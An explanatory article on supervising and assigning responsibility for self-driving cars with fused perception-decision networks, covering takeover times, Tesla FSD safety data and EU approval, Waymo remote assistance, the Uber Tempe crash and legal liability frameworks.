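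The timer limits how far a car can travel on an old decision. At the highest permitted speed, a car travels 17.5 metres before braking starts if the command lasts five seconds, and 210 metres, more than the whole course, if it lasts 60 seconds. A driving network that produces ten paths a second could have a much shorter limit. With a limit of 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about 4 metres before it began to brake.

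Such a timer protects people from a model that has stopped responding, but not from one that keeps sending bad commands. It can also act too late. In one attempt, the model Grok 4.6 sent its last command 17 seconds after the last image it received, and the car rolled 7.4 metres in the meantime. According to Grok's own review of the attempt, "expiry only starts braking; the car can still roll into a cone." The designers' choice of what happens after a rejection also matters. When the software refused a command for being too fast, the previous command stayed in force, so the refusal did not slow the car.

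Frequent stops also have drawbacks. Claude Fable 5.1 was often still working on its next command when the previous one ran out, and in one attempt the car was moving only 15 per cent of the time. The wheels also took about 4 seconds to complete most of a steering change from a standstill, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling.

GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and the other ten attempts failed. The speed limits and the timer were active in all ten, but Ramabadran and colleagues report that the safety driver ended each one by braking because the car had left the course or was about to hit something.

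## Human takeover and remote assistance

Ten of the eleven drives in the car-park test of general-purpose AI models ended when a safety driver braked. A person with a steering wheel and pedals can replace the action u whatever software produced it, so combining perception and decision does not reduce the driver's control over the car. But it can make the driver slower to notice a problem, and a takeover works only if enough time is left. Someone assisting remotely has the same difficulty, plus the delay of a radio link.

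### The time budget

A takeover succeeds only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_act + t_link < t_left.

The terms on the left are the times a person needs to notice a problem, understand it and act, plus any delay in the link. The term on the right is the time remaining before harm becomes unavoidable.

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so it reaches a hazard 30 metres ahead in about 2.2 seconds. The driver cannot use all of that time, because the car also has to stop. For a hazard at distance D, a speed v and braking at b metres per second squared, the time left before braking must begin is

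t_left = D/v − v/(2b).

With b = 7, this gives 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2 seconds at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h, the same hazard leaves 3.0 seconds. If a remote operator receives the video 0.3 seconds late and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the car, the operator has only 0.6 seconds at 50 km/h to notice, understand and act.

### Errors that show only in the car's movement

A driver often can't begin reacting when the network makes its mistake, because the mistake doesn't yet show in the car's motion. If a van is stopped in the lane, a car that has detected it and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, starts slowing about 32 metres away. Until then, a car that has missed the van moves in exactly the same way. A driver who judges only by the car's motion therefore gets the first sign of trouble at 32 metres, with 1.3 seconds left to begin hard braking.

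The driver could brake at 50 metres to be safe, but would then override the car on almost every approach, including all those it would have handled. Anyone supervising such a car has to accept either many unnecessary takeovers or a few late ones.

In a modular car, a screen that displays the scene description z can warn the driver earlier. If the van is missing from the screen at 80 metres, a driver who is watching the screen instead of the road has almost five seconds to respond. A fused car may have a similar screen, but its path may not depend on what the screen displays. A missing van is still a good reason to brake, but seeing the van on the screen is less reassuring than it would be in a modular car.

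Steering errors can leave just as little time. If a car passing a cyclist one metre away drifts towards them at half a metre per second, it will hit them in two seconds. A driver who notices the drift after 30 centimetres has 1.4 seconds left, including the time it takes to steer back.

### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

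These times can't be compared directly with the 1.2 seconds above, because people react faster when a situation is urgent. Most of the experiments also leave out the time a driver needs to notice a problem, since a sound or signal tells the driver to take over. A network that has missed a van gives no signal, so the driver has to notice the mistake unaided.

People also get worse at noticing failures when a machine rarely fails. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the gauges did much better, so competing tasks were part of the problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) found that people who had let a program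 make their route decisions still knew the facts after it failed, but they understood the situation less well and took longer to decide.

Drivers can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. In a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018), 76 people supervised a car that steered itself almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to avoid an object in its path. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Twenty-one of them still hit the object, although they had been looking at it. Many apparently misunderstood what the car could do and expected it to deal with the object.

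### Feeling in control

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked whether drivers' behaviour matches their sense of being in control. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore a virtual-reality headset and overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road. The car held 50 km/h and the participants had only a steering wheel. In every automated drive, the car steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected them.

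Each person tried both shared and traded control. In shared control, the person and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time. In traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly. It then stopped steering and resumed after the driver had relaxed for a second. People reacted about 1.3 standard deviations sooner with shared control and stayed further from a collision. The researchers used different signals to detect the start of a reaction for each type of control, which may explain some of the difference in reaction times.

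The link between feelings and behaviour was weak. The researchers tested 15 predictions and confirmed only one, that drivers would feel less understood by the car when it pushed against their steering. They had also predicted that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control, but people tended to feel more in control on drives where they had reacted later. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger movement, which may feel more like controlling the car. If so, owners' confidence that they could step in is poor evidence that they could. The researchers treat the results as preliminary because the participants were few and similar to one another.

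The automation in this study followed a recorded path, so it was neither modular nor fused. None of the other experiments used a fused network either. The human side of the study still applies to fused cars, whose drivers also have to detect a silent failure from the car's movement. The reaction times probably apply less well, because George and colleagues had told participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed once in every drive of about 100 seconds. Owners of a commercial car may go for months without needing to prevent a crash.

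### What Tesla asks of the driver

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), recently renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, is the most widely used fused system that relies on takeover. *Article 39*, Tesla's case for approval in the European Union, describes a neural network that imitates good human driving and takes input from eight cameras. Tesla classes the system as Level 2, an industry category in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes but the driver must supervise at all times. Tesla points out that the level describes who is meant to be responsible, not how capable the car is.

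Drivers using the European version of Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can take their hands off the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Sensors monitor the driver's eyes and hands. An inattentive driver gets a series of warnings and eventually can't switch the system on for a time. If the driver never responds, the car slows to a stop. The rules used to be stricter about hands. In 2024, Tesla told drivers to keep them on the wheel and suspended the system after it had shut itself off five times because of inattention, according to a release note reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*.

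Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, part of the owner's manual, warns that drivers may have to intervene on narrow roads with oncoming cars, in construction zones and at complex intersections. This helps drivers know where to be ready, but a driver on a narrow road still has to judge from the car's movement whether to intervene.

One exemption that Tesla requested from the European rules would let the car begin a manoeuvre such as a lane change even if the monitoring has just found the driver inattentive. Tesla argues that this is rare. In two months of 2025, North American drivers had received a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5 per cent of the 513 million lane changes their cars made, or about 13 million. The percentage depends on how readily the car warns drivers, and Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, considers the monitoring permissive enough to let the system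 stay engaged when drivers are inattentive (*New Tesla FSD safety data*).

Tesla has better evidence on where people look. In about 28,000 lane changes in Europe, drivers using the system checked a mirror, side window or screen before 92 per cent of changes to the right, compared with 81 per cent when driving manually. But these were Tesla's own test drivers, and the experiment by Victor and colleagues showed that people can look at a hazard and still not act.

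### Crashes and investigations

In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live motorway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles struck them, and both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the crash reports list a driver assistance system as engaged. Tesla blacked out the description of events and the software version in both reports, so the public cannot tell which system was running or why the cars had stopped. An attentive driver has more time to deal with an unwanted stop than with a missed obstacle, but may have to work out within seconds whether the car has stopped for a reason.

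American regulators are also investigating the system for running red lights, as well as for cameras blinded by glare, fog or dust. In June 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Model 3, reportedly driving itself, crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman. Earlier that month, the European Transport Safety Council had cited the red-light and camera investigations when it asked EU transport ministers to hold back (ETSC, 2026). It wants evidence that drivers do not come to rely too much on the system over months of ordinary use, which test-track trials cannot provide.

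### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's figures are favourable in every comparison it makes.

| Comparison | Tesla's result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle | More than seven times as far between major crashes | The average US vehicle is much older, and its figure counts milder crashes |
| Teslas driven manually, with modern safety features | 40 to 69% fewer major crashes, depending on the type of road | Drivers choose when to use the system |
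| Test drivers in Europe, almost 1 million miles | No crash caused by the system | Trained supervisors and too few miles |

The comparison with the average vehicle has drawn the most criticism. Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag or similar device goes off, but takes the national rate from crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include milder ones. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected to this in a letter to the US road-safety regulator, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), and noted that the government also publishes a figure for airbag crashes. Reuters showed Tesla's method to eleven traffic-safety researchers, and ten called the result misleading marketing, according to newmobility.news' *Reuters* (2026).

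Tesla replies that the towed-vehicle data are the closest match available, and that the fairest comparison is within its own fleet. Koopman agrees that the comparison within the fleet is fairer, and calculates that the advantage then falls to about 1.8 times in one of Tesla's comparisons. Even this figure is uncertain, because Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and drivers may well switch the system off when conditions get difficult.

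The critics also dispute which crashes should be attributed to the system. Tesla counts a crash if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, whereas the US regulator requires companies to report a crash if the system was active in the 30 seconds before. Five seconds covers most of the takeover times in the pooled studies, but it would exclude a crash in which a driver took over when the car was in the wrong lane, struggled to get back, and crashed eight seconds later.

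The European test record is weak evidence of safety. It shows no crashes in a million miles, but by the 3/n rule that is compatible with a rate as high as one every 330,000 miles. Tesla's customers in North America had 830 major crashes in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

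### The Dutch approval and the European vote

RDW approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026, after more than a year and a half of tests on a track and on public roads. RDW argues that strict, continuous monitoring of the driver makes the system safer than other driver assistance. The approval therefore depends on the driver as well as on the network. In its application, Tesla makes the same argument and objects to judging the system only by how well it carries out manoeuvres.

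Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because RDW has kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that RDW said it does not rely on marketing claims and had audited the data Tesla collected during testing. Other countries have relied on RDW's work. Slovenia, for example, recognised the Dutch approval instead of testing the system, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*.

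EU member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology across the EU. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65 per cent of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the national approvals given by the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries. France, previously one of the main critics, now plans to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened the driver monitoring and lowered the most that drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

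Regulators can specify these changes to the supervision and the operating limits without understanding the network. The changes may also apply beyond Tesla. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that a yes vote would oblige the European Commission to propose changes to the international rules for all assisted driving.

US and EU policy may be moving in opposite directions. *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that the EU began requiring driver-facing cameras in July 2026, in the same week that the head of the US regulator questioned whether driverless cars need manual controls at all. In a car without manual controls, the only person who can help may be a remote operator.

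### Steering a car and answering its question

Remote help takes two forms. In remote driving, a person watches live video and sends steering and braking commands that continuously replace u. The German company Vay uses remote driving to deliver rental cars to customers. Link delay affects every decision the operator makes. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay puts the car 7 metres ahead of where the operator sees it. With drones, an enemy can also jam the link.

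In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself and sends a question to a person when it needs help. Waymo's remote agents look through the car's cameras and answer the question or suggest a path, and the car's software determines how to use the answer. A delay of several seconds does no harm if the car is waiting safely, so remote assistance suits the cyclist scene, where a person has plenty of time to judge whether the car should cross a double line. It is too slow for a hazard 30 metres ahead.

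In a modular car, the planner can report to a remote agent that no legal path leads past the cyclist, and the agent can lift the penalty for crossing the line by giving permission. A fused network needs other ways to report the problem and to act on the permission.

A car can request help only if something recognises that it needs help. A timer could send a request after 20 seconds behind the same cyclist, or a program could send one when the network gives two different paths nearly equal probability. Neither method catches a confident mistake. If the network misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian's presence doesn't make its output less certain, so remote assistance deals mostly with problems that the car can detect for itself. Without readable outputs from the network, the request can contain only the car's video, and the remote agent has to work out what is wrong.

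The network must have an input for the remote agent's answer. Developers could train it to follow an overtaking command, or let the agent draw a path that replaces the network's own. A drawn path doesn't depend on the network following a command, but it goes out of date as soon as an oncoming car appears. The car would then need an independent check, or a network that can abandon the agent's path. The agent could type a sentence to a language-based model, but developers would have to measure how reliably the model acts on it.

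### When remote assistance fails

Remote assistance can fail through human error even when the car requests help appropriately. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote agent a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children could have been crossing. Perhaps the agent answered too quickly because the question was yes-or-no and came through a camera feed.

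Too many requests can also overwhelm the agents. When a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send an agent a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that replies came late, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams.

In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for roughly 3,000 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 8,400 an hour. One request per car per hour would keep only 25 agents busy. But if each car sent a request every ten minutes, agents would receive 18,000 an hour, more than twice what they could handle, and the queue would grow until whatever caused the requests ended. Staffing for an average day is therefore little help in a power cut, a flood or a large emergency,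 when many cars need an agent for the same reason.

A car that stops to wait for remote assistance can be a hazard. A letter from two senators cites an April 2026 news report that five Waymo cars blocked emergency workers during a shooting. The senators want companies to report such blockages and unplanned stops, which US crash-reporting rules don't cover. Without those reports, people outside the companies can't tell how often remote assistance comes too late.

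### Real control or someone to blame

Tesla holds that an attentive driver is an essential part of a safe system. Its tests on difficult routes in six European cities support this more strongly than its crash statistics do. Trained drivers had to intervene in 2,267 of about 233,000 test situations, including one in every 40 encounters with traffic lights. The test drives covered about 22,900 kilometres, so if each of the 2,267 cases was a separate intervention, drivers intervened about once every 10 kilometres. Tesla classed none of the interventions as safety-critical, but they clearly changed what the car did.

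Critics of supervised automation answer that ordinary owners are not trained test drivers. At one major crash every 5.3 million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would average one in more than 400 years, so almost nothing in their experience gives them a reason to stay ready. When the car makes a sudden mistake, they may have only a second to respond. On this view, supervision mainly provides a person to hold responsible, or what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

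Crash rates cannot settle the matter, because they combine the car's mistakes with the driver's corrections. Let h be the rate at which the car would crash if nobody intervened and s the share of those crashes that drivers prevent. Leaving aside crashes that drivers cause by taking over, the observed rate is

c = h(1 − s).

Tesla's rate of one major crash in 5.3 million miles does not show whether driver supervision is vital or makes little difference. The rate would be the same if the car would crash every 53,000 miles without supervision and drivers prevented 99 per cent of those crashes, or if it would crash every 5 million miles and drivers prevented 6 per cent.

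Crash data from Tesla's robotaxis in Austin provide only weak evidence about h. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles, but that count includes minor bumps, and most of the cars carried an employee who could stop them.

Tesla and crash investigators could gather better evidence. Tesla could replay a random sample of takeovers in simulation, without the driver's intervention, and count how many would have ended in a crash. It could also give randomly chosen owners stricter attention monitoring for a few months. Their crash rate should fall if supervision gives real control, but hardly change if drivers have too little time to act. Investigators could work out how long the driver in each serious crash had between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment to brake. If many had four or five seconds, that would point to inattention,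 which better monitoring might reduce, whereas if most had under a second, closer attention would not have helped them.

How much control a driver has probably depends on the type of error. A driver can correct a car that waits too long behind a cyclist or heads for the wrong exit, but has much less control over one that swerves. Sorting crashes by type of error requires the event descriptions that Tesla removes from its public crash reports.

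## Who is responsible when perception and decision cannot be separated

Suppose the car behind the cyclist pulls out while another car is approaching, swerves back to avoid it, and knocks the cyclist down. The cyclist will want to know what caused the crash, who could have prevented it, and who must answer for it or pay. If the car runs on a fused network, it may be impossible to tell whether it misjudged the gap or accepted one that was too small. Courts can often decide who must pay without knowing which.

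### Cause, prevention and answerability

When a self-driving car swerves and injures a cyclist, investigators can usually show from video and tyre marks that the swerve caused the injury. They need to separate perception from decision only if they also want to know which of the two failed. Engineers want to know this so that they can repair the fault. Companies may also need to know if one supplied the perception software and another the planner, because they will argue over who bears the cost. If a single company trained the whole network, liability doesn't have to be split between two suppliers, so combining perception and decision in one network can make that dispute simpler.

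Whether someone could have prevented an accident depends on what they knew, what they could do, and how much time they had. The safety manager who approved the release may have seen tests in which the car pulled out too early. The person in the driving seat may have had one second to react, or four. Investigators can establish both facts from documents and recordings, without reading the network's internal state.

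Who must answer for a crash or pay for it depends on people's roles and on the law. A car's owner may have to compensate a cyclist for a crash the owner neither caused nor could have prevented.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a modular system and a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could trace the failure almost step by step because the software had logged how it classified Herzberg and the path it predicted for her. The table simplifies the timeline that the NTSB published.

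| Seconds before impact | Logged classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
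| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system relabeled Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its test drivers had reported people crossing that way.

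The fault involved more than one module. Perception mislabelled Herzberg, but a system that kept her past positions could have predicted the collision from her movement alone. A rule about what to pass from classification to prediction made the labelling errors far more dangerous. A fused network has no such rule, so it might have avoided this fault, but if it had failed in another way, investigators would have had no list of labels to consult.

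The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. It did not alert the driver during that second. Uber had also decided that the car should not brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid, so it hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, it would have hit her at about 23 miles an hour if it had begun braking at once, building up to the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared at the faster rate Uber later permitted.

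Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the car's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber simulated the same scene with software from September 2018. This version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

The evidence about whether the driver could have prevented the crash came from other sources. A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, although her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site.

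Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one a few months earlier, which let it run more cars. It recorded its drivers but rarely watched the recordings. It caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in about ten months of occasional checks, but NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

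### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019). The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that gave no reasons.

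Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had only one job, to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee.

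The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB's calculation suggests Vasquez would have had enough time to respond if she had been watching. It does not show that Uber could reasonably rely on one person to watch an almost uneventful drive for hours. The logs showed exactly how Uber had designed the braking delay, but no one at the company faced charges for it.

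### Reconstructing a crash in a fused car

A car that perceives and decides with a single learned model can still record its sensor data, its instructions, its outputs and the driver's use of the pedals and wheel. Investigators can use these records to determine whether the driver or the automation was in control. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports.

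If the maker has kept the exact parameters θ of the release, investigators can also replay the crash and change one thing at a time. They compare

f(x, g; θ) with f(x′, g; θ),

where x is the recorded input and x′ an edited version. For a crash like the one in Tempe, they could remove the bicycle, brighten the scene or paint a crosswalk on the road. If the car brakes once the bicycle is gone, then the bicycle made a difference to what the car did.

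Investigators would still not know from the replay why the network acted as it did. It may have failed to recognise a person behind a bicycle, or it may have represented her correctly but learned from its training recordings that bicycles usually continue along their lane. Both would produce the same result in the replay. A probe of the network's internal state might help distinguish them, but only if researchers had shown that the network's actions depend on what the probe reads.

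Replays also have practical limits. Editing an image may leave traces that themselves affect the network. If the network has a memory, the replay must include all the input that shaped it, which may go back well before the crash. Once the replayed car acts differently from the real one, a simulator has to generate everything that follows.

Retraining tests can help to establish whether a different choice by the developers would have prevented the crash. Suppose the cyclist's lawyers argue that the maker should have collected more recordings of drivers waiting for oncoming traffic. Experts could train ten networks without such recordings and ten with them, changing only the random starting values within each group, and run all twenty through the crash scene. If q₀ is the share that pull out without the extra recordings and q₁ the share with them, the probability that the recordings would have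 prevented a given failure is

(q₀ − q₁) / q₀.

With seven failures out of ten in the first group and one in the second, this gives 0.6/0.7, or about 86 per cent. The formula assumes that the extra recordings never cause a failure that would not otherwise have happened. Ten networks in each group are too few for a precise figure, and training even that many full-size driving networks would be expensive. But a civil court often needs to decide only whether something is more likely than not.

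In the cyclist's case, such a test could show that the maker's choice of data probably led to the crash. It would not show whether the extra recordings had improved the network's estimate of the gap or made it more likely to wait for a given estimate. The cyclist could still win damages, but the engineers would have to repair the car without knowing which of the two had happened.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

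In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because neither their makers nor their users can fully predict or control what they will do. He concluded that no human is responsible for some of a machine's actions, and that the machine cannot be responsible for them either.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Neither its programmers nor the officer who sent it chose the target, and the programmers may have warned the army that it could make mistakes. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

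In the cyclist crash, the developers chose the recordings and training target from which the network learned a tendency to pull out, but they never wrote a rule telling the car to do so. The person in the driving seat had seen the car wait behind many cyclists and had no reason to expect it to overtake. On Matthias's account, neither the developers nor the person in the driving seat is responsible for the manoeuvre.

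The size of the responsibility gap depends on what people must be able to predict to be held responsible. The developers could have predicted that some of their cars would misjudge some gaps in traffic, and could have measured how often, even though nobody could have predicted that this car would pull out at this moment. If responsibility requires only that general knowledge, the responsibility gap is much smaller. The same reasoning applies to modular cars, whose engineers could not have predicted the sequence of labels in the Tempe crash either.

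### Four kinds of gap

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four different responsibility gaps, and that opacity and complexity contribute to them as much as learning does. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) apply these gaps to automated vehicles in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*. The table applies them to the cyclist crash.

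| Gap | What is missing | In the cyclist crash |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | The developers were careful and the driver had no time to act |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to each other | An engineer cannot tell the cyclist why the car pulled out |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public agencies for their decisions | The authority that approved the car cannot explain why it judged the car safe, or will not |
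| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duties and the motivation to fulfil them | The people who selected the recordings never realised that they were deciding how the car overtakes |

Combining perception and decision probably affects moral accountability most directly. An Uber engineer could have told Herzberg's family that the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed how it classified her. An engineer of a car that combines the two functions may be able to describe only how the system was trained and tested.

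Active responsibility may suffer too. Someone who writes a penalty for crossing a solid line knows that they are making a decision about traffic law, but someone who removes duplicate recordings from a collection may be making the same decision without noticing. Developers can make people aware of such decisions without making the network easier to interpret, for example by requiring whoever approves the recordings to report how often the drivers in them cross solid lines.

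### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a different danger, that people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) defines the responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility people are assigned and the control they have. The paper is about generative AI software, but its definition also fits test drivers well.

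The Tempe crash is only partly an example. Vasquez bore some of the blame, because she could have prevented it and she broke a rule that Uber had taught her. But she had no say in the size of the crew, the braking delay or the decision to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority. By that standard, Vasquez should have answered for looking away and Uber's managers for making her the only safeguard, but the criminal courts dealt only with her.

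A fused network could make this imbalance worse, because the evidence about the human would be much clearer than the evidence about the machine. A camera shows to within a fraction of a second when the driver looked away, but the network's log doesn't record what the network took the cyclist to be. Investigators who want a definite cause may settle for the driver's inattention because they can see it. In the cyclist crash, the video might show the driver glancing at a screen just before the car pulled out, although even an attentive driver would have had too little time to stop the car.

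### Responsibility for taking the risk

One reply to Matthias is that choosing to use an unpredictable system is itself a reason to hold someone responsible. A person who lets a dangerous dog run loose is responsible if it bites someone, even if nobody could have known whom it would bite.

The reply is strongest for a company with a large fleet. If 10,000 cars each overtake two cyclists a day, that makes about 7.3 million overtakes a year. If one in five million ends in a collision, the company should expect one or two collisions a year. The company cannot predict where they will happen, but it has decided to accept them. The reply is weaker for an owner who bought one car and believed the maker's assurances.

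It is also harder to apply to a fault that nobody suspected. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers an answer, though it discusses AI agents that act for long periods without step-by-step supervision, such as one that handles a researcher's email, and not vehicles. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. The paper adopts Kiener's reply that a person who had no chance to prevent a particular harm may still have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. The car's maker could not foresee this collision, but it had years to guard against hitting cyclists.

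Being answerable in this sense means having to give reasons when the people affected demand them, which is different from being to blame. The company might justify its conduct by showing that it tested the car thoroughly, released it with good reason and had evidence that the car injured fewer cyclists than human drivers do. Or it might admit that its tests were inadequate but offer an excuse, such as that nobody could reasonably have known about the missing case. Blame is appropriate only if the company has neither a justification nor an excuse. So the reply shows that someone must answer for the cyclist's injury, but not that anyone did wrong.

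### Several people at once

Another reply is that it is a mistake to look for a single responsible person. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for the others. The person who uses a system and the company that supplied it can each be fully responsible for the same harm.

In the cyclist crash, the developers can answer for the recordings and the training target, the safety manager for the release, the authority for its approval, and the driver for paying attention, whether perception or decision failed. The tracing condition of meaningful human control is more demanding. It requires at least one person who both understands the system well enough and knows that they may have to answer for it, so it is not met if four people each understand only part of the matter.

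In practice, each of the four may also refer the cyclist to the other three. Baum and colleagues regard this as a problem of organisation, since the responsible people exist and someone only has to decide who answers first. That may be optimistic for cars, because their account covers one person who directs an AI system and excludes cases in which several people share this role or an institution holds it. Most car crashes involve a company, an owner and a public authority.

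### How the law avoids looking inside the network

Legislators have mostly dealt with these problems by specifying in advance who is responsible or must pay. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only once a company has become its "authorised self-driving entity" and taken responsibility for how it drives. Prosecutors then cannot charge the person in the driving seat for how the car drove itself, unless that person ignored a proper demand to take over. The Act's safety standard is based on careful and competent human drivers, so a regulator can judge safety from the car's behaviour. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to falsify or withhold safety information. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

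The cyclist scene would turn out differently in Great Britain than the experts' discussion suggests. Drivers there may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist moving at no more than 10 miles an hour if the road is clear. The cyclist in the scene rides at about 8, so the car could legally overtake while the oncoming lane was empty. If it pulled out in front of another car, the company would have to answer to the regulator.

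The Act received royal assent in May 2024, but its main provisions are not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

Germany's law on driverless vehicles, in force since July 2021, requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving function remotely and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to decide. A car behind a parked van would have to do this if passing meant crossing a solid line, but a car behind a slow cyclist might not, because it can legally keep following. The law therefore requires a control point for the decision, and a fused network that outputs a path can provide one.

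The vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, must compensate victims regardless of fault and carry insurance that also covers the supervisor. The law lists 13 kinds of data that the keeper must store, including position, speed, weather, the software version and commands from outside. The list does not include how the vehicle classified the objects around it, so the law does not require a log like the one in Tempe, even for a modular vehicle.

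The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial software update can count as a new product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

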